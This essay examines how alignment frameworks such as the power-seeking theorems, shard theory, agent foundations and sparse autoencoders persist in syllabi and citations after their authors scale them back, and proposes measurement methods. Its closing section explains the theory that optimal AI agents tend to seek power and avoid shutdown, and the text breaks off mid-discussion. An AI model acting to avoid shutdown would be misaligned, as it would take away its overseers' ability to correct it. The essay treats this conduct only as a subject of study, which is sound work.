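# Persistence of scaled-back alignment frameworks in reading lists, wikis and citations

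## What a forum framework is and how its author can withdraw from it

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. Designers can go wrong by specifying a goal badly, or by training a system that learns something other than the specified goal. Many people in the field worry most about systems so capable that nobody could undo such a mistake. The field is young, and much of its vocabulary comes from two websites rather than journals.

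The older site, LessWrong, is a discussion forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Alignment Forum, its smaller and more technical offshoot, opened on 29 October 2018. LessWrong's lead developer, Habryka (2018), presented it in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a hub for technical research and named easier entry for newcomers as one of its core goals. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Arnold (2018) wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that the change was made because the earlier site had served a single school of thought, and researchers with other approaches needed to be in the same conversation. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, so a post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. In its first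 three years, the Alignment Forum received roughly two thousand posts from several hundred researchers.

Neither site works like a journal, where editors send manuscripts to referees before publication and publishers can attach a retraction notice to an article that later proves unsound. The Alignment Forum mainly checks who can post, rather than what they write. In 2021, between 50 and 100 members could post without review, and any of them could promote another person's LessWrong post to the forum. Outsiders cannot easily see how the moderators choose members. One researcher they turned down complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* that the process was long and opaque. Once a post is up, readers handle quality control by voting and commenting.

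Researchers who post on a forum can get objections within hours and share material that would otherwise go unpublished. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a set of mostly disappointing results on the forum because they did not think the results were a good fit for a paper. But nobody is responsible for marking a post as withdrawn. An author who changes their mind may edit the post, write a new one, leave a comment, mention it on a personal website or do nothing, so a reader who follows an old link has no standard place to check.

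Some forum work does go through peer review. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which presents a formal theory of why AI agents might seek power, appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. But peer review does little for the problem at issue here. Alex Turner later regretted the paper because of what readers infer from its theorems. He has not reported an error in the proofs, the kind of mistake a referee might have caught.

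### A framework is more than a claim

A *forum framework* is a set of concepts or a research programme for alignment that its authors first set out or mainly developed in posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or their predecessors.

Impact measures are one example. Suppose someone asks a robot to clean a room as fast as possible and it breaks a vase on the way. The designer can't list everything the robot must not break, because the list would never end. In 2018 Turner, then a doctoral student, was working on another option, which was to give the robot a roughly right goal and penalise it for any action with a large effect. He proposed to measure the size of an effect by how much the action changes the robot's ability to achieve a range of other, randomly generated goals. Smashing the vase makes some of those goals harder to achieve, so the robot is penalised even though nobody mentioned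 vases.

Experiments can test individual claims within this framework, such as the claim that Turner's penalty prevents side effects in a particular environment. He tested that in 2020 in a large and chaotic simulated world, and the agent did its job while leaving the fragile patterns around it mostly alone. The framework itself is a much larger bet, that "impact" is the right thing to define and that low-impact agents are a promising route to useful and safe AI, and no single experiment can settle it. Although his experiments went well, by October 2024 Turner found the suggested uses quaint, because a robot that runs on a language model would be unlikely to misunderstand a request to tidy up and cause such side effects. The results still held, but he no longer thought the situation that had made them important was likely.

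A framework can also stay in use after losing one of its central claims, because its users drop that claim but keep the vocabulary.

Two of the frameworks discussed later fit the definition loosely. Yudkowsky first published coherent extrapolated volition as an institute paper, before LessWrong existed, but much of the discussion since has been in forum posts. Sparse autoencoders are a technique for studying neural networks, and researchers have developed them in ordinary papers at least as much as on the forum. Both are useful here because the withdrawals are so explicit.

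### Five kinds of withdrawal

The *originator* of a framework is the person or group who introduced it and gets public credit for it. An originator *scales back* a framework by publicly renouncing it, narrowing it, giving it lower priority or stopping work on it. What a reader should conclude depends heavily on which of these the originator did and why, so it is a mistake to lump them together as "the author has moved on".

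Turner wrote in October 2024 that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the power-seeking paper so that it would stop misleading people about what training produces. The paper's theorems remain true of optimal policies, meaning those that score as high as possible on a given reward. Turner rejects using them to forecast the behaviour of systems that developers actually train. Anyone who assigns or cites the paper to support such a forecast should add a note that its first author rejects that inference. The note doesn't have to say that Turner is right, since he could be wrong about his own work.

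**Declaring the text outdated.** Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In the opening paragraph of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) joked that the information would hold until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added an update saying that it had taken two days, though the text "isn't too far from the mark". This warning gives readers reason to distrust the details and look for a later statement, but not to think that he had dropped the central idea, and it doesn't identify which part was outdated.

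An author can set a framework aside while still believing it. Shard theory describes the motives of people and AI systems as many drives that different situations activate, rather than one fixed goal. Turner, who developed it with Quintin Pope, turned to experimental work at the end of 2022, and two years later he still called the theory broadly correct. His departure is therefore very weak evidence about whether the theory is true. But the gaps he left will stay open unless someone else fills them, which a course organiser might want to know before giving the theory a week of the syllabus.

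**Stopping for organisational reasons.** Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into what agency, goals and reasoning are. For years it was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In its 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications its top focus (MIRI, 2024). It then announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024.

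A programme that ends only because its institute has run short of staff or money may still be sound. MIRI's stated reason, however, was that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had become pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in the time available. That is a judgement about the research, but it also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will advance. Someone who expects slower progress could agree that the work takes a long time and still think it worth doing.

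An author can withdraw from a framework by deprioritising it after a measured negative result. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to break a language model's internal activity into many separate features, ideally ones that a person can name. Smith and colleagues tested whether such features help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests in disguises the detector had not met in training. A simple linear classifier on the model's raw activity did this almost perfectly, but classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team lowered the priority of fundamental research on the technique "for the moment" and explicitly denied that it was useless.

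In this case, readers can examine and repeat the test instead of taking the researchers' word, though it covers only one use of the technique. Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but did not think it was enough on its own to justify changing course. They also gave weight to other groups' failures and to known defects in the features. The DeepMind team is an "originator" only in a loose sense. It had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, as had much of the interpretability community, and it could withdraw only its own effort.

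The boundaries between these kinds of withdrawal are not sharp, and a withdrawal can widen over time. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, reported that the team had shifted from aiming to fully reverse-engineer models towards work it could check against practical tasks (Nanda, 2025). A reader who knew only the earlier post would know the direction of the change but underestimate its extent.

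### Originators do not own ideas

An originator's withdrawal is good evidence against an idea, because the originator knows the work well and had good reason to want it to succeed. Still, it is the judgement of one person or group, and it can be influenced by things that have no bearing on whether the idea is right, such as fatigue, a new job or a revised guess about how much time remains. Other people may keep the idea for reasons the originator never had or no longer finds persuasive.

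In the argument over sparse autoencoders, for example, Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the harmful-intent test could not support the conclusions some readers would draw from it. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that split a model's activity into understandable features and missed nothing, might not beat an ordinary classifier at this task. If so, the failure is evidence against interpretability in general as a tool for such jobs, and only weak evidence against autoencoders. The DeepMind researchers answered that they had changed course because of several failed applications, and that a technique as good as people had hoped should not need such a long search for a convincing use.

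Marks conceded that people who had wanted an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's workings probably did need to change their views a lot, but said he had been treating the technique as a fancy form of clustering all along. This distinction seems right, because the negative results greatly weaken the ambitious hope but leave the modest use mostly intact. Even *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post from researchers who also had discouraging results, allows that it is reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version if one has a promising direction.

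Agent foundations is a plainer example, because work on it continued after MIRI closed the team. Abram Demski, who helped build the programme, lost his job in the closure. In August 2024 he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he was getting back to the research even though he had not yet secured funding, so it would be odd to call the programme abandoned.

So anyone who calls a framework "superseded" has to argue, case by case, what has replaced it, for which purpose, and on what evidence. A syllabus is not wrong merely because it still includes a scaled-back framework. The more serious fault is to omit the originator's later view, or the negative result, where either would change how a newcomer uses the framework.

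### Where old frameworks stay in circulation

*Persistence* means that a framework still appears in sources issued or revised after its originator scaled it back. There are four places to look for it, each with different readers.

Courses reach people who are deciding whether to enter the field and have little basis for discounting what they are assigned. The best-known one, AI Safety Fundamentals, grew out of a Cambridge reading group whose newcomers kept getting lost. Its second run drew 230 applicants, and thousands of people have since taken it. Organisers can revise a syllabus every time they teach it, so they have regular chances to respond when an author withdraws from a framework. A later version of AI Safety Fundamentals dropped agent foundations.

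People who teach themselves from introductory guides have no facilitator to tell them that an author has had second thoughts. The Alignment Forum has long recommended four sequences of posts to beginners, including one on agent foundations and one on iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's scheme for building trustworthy AI in steps. In late 2021, at least one newcomer started with the agent foundations sequence because it was listed first, and found it a confusing introduction.

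People usually visit a wiki to look up an unfamiliar term. Editors can add or remove a caution in a minute. An earlier copy of LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry said that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost immediately after he published it, but the remark is missing from LessWrong's version of 17 April 2026.

Academic citations carry a framework to philosophers, policy analysts and machine learning researchers who may never read LessWrong. Published papers rarely change, so only papers written after a withdrawal can show whether the framework has persisted. Even then, a paper may cite a framework without relying on it. The philosopher David Thorstad, for example, cites Turner's theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show* to ask how far they support the fear that AI will soon threaten humanity. A raw citation count would not distinguish his paper from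 one that relies on the theorems.

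## How to measure whether a framework persists

Nobody appears to have measured how long forum frameworks persist after their authors stop supporting them. But researchers in medicine and psychology have studied a similar question, which is what happens to a published claim after better evidence contradicts it. Most of their methods apply to citations of alignment work, and some apply to reading lists. Their results give a rough idea of what to expect.

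### Contradicted claims in medicine and psychology

In 1993, two large observational studies found that people who took vitamin E had about 40% fewer cardiovascular events. In January 2000, a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, examined how later articles cited the 1993 studies. They sampled articles from 1997, when the evidence for vitamin E looked strongest; from 2001, soon after HOPE; and from 2005, after a meta-analysis had found a higher risk of death at high doses. They copied out the sentences around each citation and judged whether each article was favourable to vitamin E, unfavourable or equivocal.

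In 1997, 77% of the articles citing the studies were favourable. That share fell to 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005, five years after a large trial, while the unfavourable share rose from 2% to 34%. The favourable share alone overstates how much support persisted in medicine, because far fewer articles were citing the studies by 2005. Tatsioni and colleagues sampled a third of the citing articles in 1997, half in 2001 and all in 2005, so their counts imply roughly 123, 64 and 28 favourable articles in those years. The number of favourable articles fell by more than three quarters, while their share fell by about a third.

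Some of that drop is expected, since most papers are cited less as they age. To allow for this, Tatsioni and colleagues looked at everything the same journal had published in 1993. In 2006, those papers drew 55% of the citations they had drawn in 1997, whereas the two vitamin E papers were down to 20% of their peak. So researchers did turn away from the studies, but many who kept citing them still believed the claim.

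Compared with articles from 1997, articles from 2001 and 2005 that also cited HOPE had about a twentieth of the odds of being favourable. Articles that left HOPE out showed no clear change. The trial may have changed readers' minds, or people who already doubted vitamin E may have been more likely to cite it. The design can't separate these explanations. The results still show that a researcher should record whether a text mentions the contrary evidence, as well as whether its author still favours the claim.

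Tatsioni and colleagues also looked at articles from 2006 that cited two other contradicted claims. Randomised trials had overturned the claim that beta-carotene prevents cancer about a decade earlier, yet 10 of the 16 citing articles were favourable, and nine of those ten did not mention the trials. The claim that estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease was not contradicted until 2004. Of the 47 articles citing it, 29 were favourable, but about half of those cited the contrary trial and gave many reasons why it might not be conclusive, such as the women's age or the type of hormone. People seem to argue with recent contradictions and forget old ones, though two claims are too few to establish a pattern. If alignment is similar, old withdrawals are the ones to worry about, because a newcomer who reads a text that omits them sees no sign of a dispute.

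Psychology offers a cleaner test, because researchers have repeated many of its well-known experiments. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) tracked citations of four findings that had failed badly in large replications. One was ego depletion, the idea that people who have just used their self-control have less of it left. The classic experiment had 67 participants and found a very large effect, about two standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people, the effect was close to zero.

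Even after results like this, Hardwicke and colleagues found only a small decline in favourable citations and a small rise in unfavourable ones. Most articles that cited the original studies did not mention the replication. Of those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly defended the original. Hardwicke and colleagues consider such a defence healthy, because a replication can have faults too. The same should apply to a course organiser who keeps a framework and explains why its author might be wrong to drop it.

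Retraction does not reliably solve the problem either. Hardwicke and colleagues note that earlier research found retracted articles can keep receiving favourable citations.

Larger studies have disagreed about whether failed replications reduce citations. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, compared 95 replicated psychology studies with a contrast group and found little evidence that citations adjusted to the replication results. Von Hippel (2022) used the same replication project and estimated more citations after a successful replication and fewer after a failed one, as expected, but neither effect was close to statistical significance.

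*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) compared the yearly citations of 228 papers before and after they failed to replicate, adjusting for how citations usually rise and fall with a paper's age. On average, a failure was associated with 14% fewer citations, about 21 a year instead of the 24 the model otherwise predicted. The gap widened with time. Clark and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as related research that cast doubt on the same findings, and they did not check whether the remaining citations were favourable.

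These results are less contradictory than they look. Clark and colleagues estimated that their design needs about 100 failed replications to have an 80% chance of detecting the initial drop. Schafmeister's 95 replications included successes, so he had fewer failures than that and could easily have missed a modest decline. The sample-size problem is worse in alignment, where only a handful of frameworks have been clearly withdrawn. With six cases, a researcher can describe what happened to the citations but can't expect to learn much from a significance test.

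One reason to expect a stronger response in alignment than in psychology is that the originator of an alignment framework withdraws it, whereas most of the failures that Clark and colleagues studied came from large replication projects. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports that people's belief in a finding dropped sharply when its original authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. But an acknowledgement can only affect readers who see it.

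### The reading lists in the sample

No index records what courses assign, so anyone counting reading lists has to find them first. The sample for the six cases is ten documents from 2021 to 2026. Only two of them list every week's texts and separate the core readings from the optional ones.

One curriculum is from AI Safety Fundamentals, originally called AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* sets out the 2022 edition, with eight weeks of readings and short comments on many of them. A fellowship used the other, *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum (2025)*, which does not name the group behind it.

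The other eight documents show less. The core readings are available for the version of AGI Safety Fundamentals that Ngo prepared in late 2021, but the optional ones are not. BlueDot, which later ran the course, has a page for each unit. *Unit 8*, from the 2023 course, and *Unit 7*, from the more advanced Alignment 201, both list required and optional titles on agent foundations, but a reader needs an account to open the texts. BlueDot also has a *Template Session Plan* (2024), which gives unit titles and classroom activities, and a current course page, *Technical AI Safety*, which gives topics. Outlines like these can show that a framework no longer has its own week, but not that it has disappeared from the readings.

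The university lists are also uneven. TAISI, a group in Toronto, shows only week titles for autumn 2025. Barak (2025) marks some texts as pre-lecture reading in *CS 2881R*, his graduate course on AI safety at Harvard, but several weeks have no texts. *Week 6* from MAIA, a group at MIT, covers interpretability and includes a text from 2026. A saved copy has recommended and further readings but nothing under the core heading.

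These ten documents reflect fewer than ten independent decisions. TAISI, for example, describes its curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's. If BlueDot keeps an outdated reading and five student groups copy the list, a simple count gives six courses that assign it, although only one team chose it.

The spring 2025 curriculum contains no such admission, but some of its wording matches Ngo's 2022 text exactly. Its introduction to machine learning even refers readers to a "Learn More" section at the end, which exists in Ngo's document but not in this one. The two fully readable lists are therefore related, but the organisers evidently replaced many of the readings. The 2025 list has 30 core items, excluding the optional introduction and the week on red teaming, which has no core heading. Twelve of the 30 also appear in Ngo's list, seven as core readings and five as optional ones.

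An estimate of how many newcomers will see a framework should include copied lists, because people read those too. To find out how organisers respond to a withdrawal, it makes more sense to group related lists into families and count each family once. Changes within a family are still informative. When organisers move a text from the optional readings to the core, as they did five times here, somebody must have chosen to do it, whereas a text that stays where it was may have been chosen again or never reviewed.

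Old pages can also mislead researchers. Ngo's 2022 curriculum opens with a notice that it is archived and obsolete. BlueDot's 2023 unit on agent foundations had no such notice in a copy saved in March 2026, so someone who found it through a search engine could reasonably think it was part of a current course. A researcher should therefore date each list by the cohort that used it and check whether the organisation still offers the course. A page that remains online is evidence that a self-taught reader might come across the framework, but not that anyone still assigns it.

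The sample can show that a particular list included a particular text, and sometimes what the organisers wrote beside it, but it is far too small and too interrelated to estimate what percentage of alignment courses still teach a framework. That estimate would require every edition of the BlueDot courses since 2021, and dated lists from a few dozen university groups chosen without regard to what they teach.

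### Dating and coding the mentions

The protocol starts with the date of withdrawal, which should come from a public, dated statement by the originator, because an organiser can't respond to an unannounced change of mind. If the originator withdrew in stages, the researcher should use the earliest statement that amounts to scaling back, then repeat the analysis with the later ones. For sparse autoencoders, that means measuring first from the Google DeepMind team's 2025 post on its negative results, then from Nanda's talk in December of that year.

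Coherent extrapolated volition does not fit this scheme well. Yudkowsky's 2004 warning came long before any of the courses existed, so no edition predates it, and it makes little sense to measure how quickly organisers reacted. Researchers can still count the lists that contain the idea and check whether they include a warning.

The next step is to collect every dated edition of each source, including those from before the withdrawal and those that leave the framework out. Lists can also change between editions. In 2021, Ngo replaced one of the readings on AI systems' goals after a former participant commented on the published outline. The researcher should save a dated copy of each list, since a link to a live document may lead to a different list a month later.

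For academic citations, it makes sense to exclude the calendar year of the withdrawal. Hardwicke and colleagues did this with the year of each replication because many articles were already on their way to publication. Courses need a shorter exclusion period, perhaps a month or two, since organisers usually settle the readings shortly before the course starts.

Then the researcher codes each mention. On a reading list, the basic distinction is between core and optional readings, but some lists do not make it clearly. Ngo sometimes asked participants to read one of three texts, none of which is core because a participant could skip any one of them. MAIA has three tiers of reading, and Barak has a label for advance reading. It is safest to record the organiser's label first and convert it to core or optional afterwards, so that somebody else can check the conversion.

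The same framework may also appear in several formats. Ngo lists Turner and colleagues' work on power-seeking as a video, with links to a blog post and the paper. These should count as one mention, because offering three formats doesn't show that an organiser is more attached to the idea.

Deciding whether a mention is flagged takes more judgement. A mention is flagged only if readers can learn from it about the originator's later view or the negative result. Ngo recommends Yudkowsky's list of reasons for expecting disaster and points to Christiano's reply for "some pushback". This is useful to a student, but it is not a flag, because Christiano's disagreement doesn't show whether Yudkowsky changed his mind.

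A flag can also be a separate reading. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue with each other and a human judges who is right. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano later described a serious problem with this proposal. A judge may be unable to settle a debate without checking an impossibly large number of smaller claims. In 2022, Ngo made both the proposal and the reading on this problem core. In the spring 2025 curriculum, the first is still core but the second is optional, so a participant who does only the core reading learns about debate but not the problem. The coder should therefore record where the flag is as well as whether there is one.

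For academic papers, the coder copies the sentences around each citation and decides whether the author relies on the framework, describes it or criticises it. If a paper cites the framework several times, Tatsioni and colleagues' rule works well. Under this rule, the coder considers all the passages together and records the position the author ends up taking. Sometimes the author takes no position, for example when borrowing only a mathematical definition. Hardwicke and colleagues put these cases in a separate category, which is better than guessing.

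The result also depends on which papers are sampled. In a second sample, of 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE, Tatsioni and colleagues found only 6 favourable to vitamin E, compared with half of the articles that cited the original studies that year. Neither sample represents all medical opinion. A researcher who looks only at papers citing a forum framework will therefore overestimate its popularity, and should also look for papers that cite the originator's withdrawal or the negative result.

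Two people should code everything separately before they compare answers. The coders in the vitamin E study did this and agreed very closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.91. Hardwicke and colleagues had a second person review the first person's decisions, which led to changes in 5% of cases. This check is useful, but it doesn't measure how often two people would agree on their own, because the reviewer has already seen an answer.

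Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement is important when nearly all the answers are the same, as they will be if few lists flag anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two coders look at 40 mentions. They agree that four are flagged and 32 are not, and each sees a flag in two mentions where the other does not. They agree 90% of the time, but since each calls 85% of the mentions unflagged, they would agree about 75% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.61. For ordered scales, such as favourable, equivocal and unfavourable, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between neighbouring answers as less serious than one between opposite ends.

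Clark and colleagues expected that AI would soon be able to do this kind of coding. A language model could code far more citations than two people could, but researchers would still need to check its answers against a sample that people had coded independently.

### Four measures

The share of lists is the simplest measure:

share of lists = lists from a given year that include the framework ÷ all lists from that year

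Calculating this separately for all appearances and for core readings shows when a framework has moved from the core to the optional readings. Such a framework has lost most of its audience, even though its figure for all appearances stays the same.

The flagged share shows how often readers get a warning:

flagged share = flagged mentions ÷ all mentions

The share of listings that flag a framework's withdrawal needs to be read alongside the share of all reading lists that still include the framework. If careful organisers drop the framework after it is withdrawn, only careless ones still list it, so the flagged share can fall even though the field as a whole is behaving better.

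The removal lag measures speed:

removal lag = date of the first edition that drops or flags the framework − date of withdrawal

Some lists still include the framework, unflagged, in their latest edition. The researcher knows only that their lag in responding is longer than the time between the withdrawal and that edition. Statisticians call such cases *censored*. Leaving these lists out would be a bad mistake, because they are often the slowest, and the average would then cover only organisers who responded.

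The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which comes from medical research on how long patients survive. Each time a list drops or flags the framework, the calculation uses only the lists that the researcher is still able to observe:

share still unchanged after the event = share unchanged before it × (1 − lists that change ÷ lists still under observation)

A censored list stays in the calculation only until its latest edition. The method assumes that lists that drop out would have behaved much like those that remain. This may be wrong for reading lists, since an organiser who has stopped updating a course probably pays less attention to new developments.

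The change in citations needs a comparison group:

citation change = (average log citations after withdrawal − average log citations before) − the same difference for matched papers

"Log citations" here means the natural logarithm of one plus the number of citations a paper receives in a year. Clark and colleagues used the same transformation. Adding one keeps the logarithm defined for years in which nobody cited the paper. Logarithms measure proportional change, so a paper that goes from 10 citations to 20 shows about the same growth as one that goes from 100 to 200.

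The vitamin E figures show how to read the result. The two papers fell to about 20% of their peak and papers from the same journal fell to about 55% of their earlier level. The difference between the logarithms of those figures is about −1.0, which means that the vitamin E papers had roughly 64% fewer citations than they would have had if they had aged like their neighbours. (The added one makes no real difference with numbers this large.)

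Clark and colleagues compared each paper with its own earlier history rather than with matched papers, because they worried that papers chosen for replication differ from those left alone. They describe an analysis by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy that supports this worry. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that succeeded, even before anyone had tried to replicate them. Subtracting the earlier citation level removes a constant difference of this kind. It is also possible to estimate how citations normally change with age from 228 papers, but not from one or two per framework, so matched papers are more practical here.

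### A worked example

In this invented example, the originator of a framework renounces it on 1 March 2023, and a researcher finds four unrelated reading lists that had included it.

| List | How successive editions treat the framework | Removal lag |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023, core; January 2024, core; January 2025, absent | 22 months |
| B | September 2022, core; September 2023, optional with a flag | 6 months |
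| C | January 2023, optional; January 2026, optional without a flag | More than 34 months |
| D | September 2022, core; September 2024, core without a flag; no later edition | More than 18 months |

In the latest editions, three of the four lists include the framework, so its share is 75%. Only list D has it as a core reading. List B is the only one of the three that flags it, so the flagged share is one third. If a student group had copied list A in 2024 and the researcher mistook the copy for an independent list, the share of lists would rise to 80% and the flagged share would fall to one quarter.

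The two known lags average 14 months, which is too low because it ignores the lists that never changed. In the Kaplan–Meier calculation, list B changes after six months, so 75% remain unchanged. List D drops out of the calculation at 18 months. When list A changes at 22 months, only A and C are still under observation, so the share unchanged halves to 37.5%. The median lag is therefore 22 months. With four lists, this estimate is very uncertain, and a single new list could shift it by a year.

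Suppose that the framework's main paper received 20 citations in each of the two years before 2023 and 30 in each of the two years after it, while matched papers went from 20 to 45 a year. The citation change is about −0.39, which means the paper received about a third fewer citations than expected from the matched papers. A reader who looked only at the paper's own citations would see an increase and conclude that the withdrawal had no effect, or even that it helped.

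### Problems with counting citations

A rising count like this one is likely in any growing field, and AI safety has grown quickly. In 2021, one run of AGI Safety Fundamentals had around 150 participants, and BlueDot now reports having trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Not all of them write papers, but a field that recruits on this scale will produce more citations of nearly everything, including ideas its senior researchers have dropped.

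Matched papers solve this only if they come from a field growing at the same rate. Tatsioni and colleagues and Hardwicke and colleagues used papers from the same journal and year, which is easy to do and leaves little room for choosing a convenient comparison. For an alignment paper at a large machine learning conference, this method would mostly select papers on other topics. Other alignment papers from the same year, with similar citations before the withdrawal, are a closer match. But if authors who stop citing one alignment framework start citing another instead, the comparison papers gain citations because of the withdrawal, and the estimated decline will be too large. It would be best to report the result with both comparison groups. If the two results differ greatly, the citation data can't settle the question.

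Citation counts also mix approval with criticism. This seems to be a small problem in psychology. Clark and colleagues report estimates that between 3% (von Hippel) and 12% (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy) of citations after a failed replication are negative. If critical citations become more common after a failure, support falls by more than the total count does. The share of critical citations could well be higher for alignment frameworks, since philosophers such as Thorstad have written whole papers disputing them. A critical paper might also cite a framework many times, so it is better to count citing papers than individual citations.

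Citation databases lack much of the relevant material, and this is the hardest problem to correct. Tatsioni et al. and Hardwicke et al. took their counts from Web of Science, which covers journals and similar publications. That suits research on vitamin E, but it would miss most discussion of a framework that began as a series of forum posts. Clark et al. used Google Scholar, which covers more, but no general index of scholarship tracks every link between forum posts.

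Frameworks with a published paper will look more persistent in citation counts than frameworks without one, even if people use them equally. The power-seeking theorems have a conference paper that authors can cite. Shard theory is described mostly in posts, and an author who borrows the idea might link to a post in a footnote or cite nothing. A fair comparison would require searching the full text of papers for the names of frameworks and for links to the main posts.

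Hardwicke and colleagues could check whether an author who cited an original experiment also cited the replication, because both were journal articles. In alignment, a framework may be withdrawn in a comment under a post. An academic author could know about the comment and still not cite it, because a referee might not accept it as a reference. A missing citation is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance in alignment than in psychology, and the coder has to read what the author claims for the framework.

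## Power-seeking theorems: the author's regret and the continuing citations

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro conjectured that very capable AI systems would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, almost whatever their goals were. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make people look happy could both use more computers, and neither could finish its work if unplugged. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. It is a large part of the case that advanced AI could be dangerous even if nobody intends any harm. When Turner began studying it in 2019, he knew of only one earlier attempt to prove any of it mathematically, in a toy setting.

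Turner published the power-seeking theorems with four colleagues in 2021. He has since renounced the main use people make of them, but not the mathematics.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a finite set of states, like the possible screens of a video game. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward is worth after one step of delay. When γ is near 0, almost nothing beyond the next step counts, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1.

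Power, in the paper, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The formal version, written POWER, is an average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent could collect under R starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

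Turner's LessWrong explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, illustrates this with a small game. An agent can eat some candy now, or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. It then stays forever in whichever of the three endings it picked. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The reward for the candy averages 1/2, while the better of the two rewards available after waiting averages 2/3. (The best of n such numbers averages n ÷ (n + 1).) So for a patient agent, waiting leads to a state with more POWER.

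That doesn't yet show what the agent will do, so Turner counts the reward functions that make each action optimal. A patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward for candy with the reward for waiting, so each action is optimal for half of reward functions.

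The imbalance can be larger when one action keeps more options open. In a tic-tac-toe position that Turner describes, one move leaves five possible final boards, while every other move ends the game at once. For a patient agent with random rewards, the move that continues the game is best for half of all goals, and each of the others is best for a tenth.

Random rewards are an artificial assumption, and a sceptic could choose different odds that favour the candy. The 2021 paper deals with this by shuffling rewards instead of drawing them at random. Take any three numbers, say 5 for candy, 2 for chocolate and 1 for the hug, and assign them to the endings in every possible order. There are six orders. Candy gets the 5 in two of them, and chocolate or the hug gets it in the other four. A patient agent should therefore wait in four cases out of six, and any other three different numbers would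 give the same result. (The paper shuffles the rewards of all the states, but the ones the agent only passes through hardly matter if it is patient.)

The proof pairs each order that ranks candy's reward highest with the order produced by swapping candy's reward with chocolate's. Chocolate is then the best ending, so the agent should wait. Different orders that favour candy always produce different orders that favour waiting, so the orders that favour candy can never be in the majority. The orders in which the hug is best add to those that favour waiting.

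In general, the argument works only if the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other. This is the "symmetry" in the paper's abstract. "Most" reward functions then favour the larger set, meaning that for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This general guarantee is weaker than the two thirds in the candy game.

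The application that interests people most is shutdown, which Turner and colleagues represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. If a patient agent has many other places where it could settle, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the shutdown state. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

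The definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is usually optimal. An appendix gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, going after the extra options is a detour. The theorems therefore need conditions on the environment, and "power-seeking is usually optimal" is too broad a summary.

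Turner and colleagues were fairly careful about the paper's limits. The results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They expected the main conclusions to generalise, and conjectured that patient optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but did not prove this. In their conclusion, they warn that the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

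### Why Turner changed his mind

Turner's later objection has two parts. The simpler one is that training doesn't produce optimal policies. Real environments are too complicated, and a trained system learns whatever behavior worked well enough. The 2021 paper already included this caveat but left the gap for future work to close.

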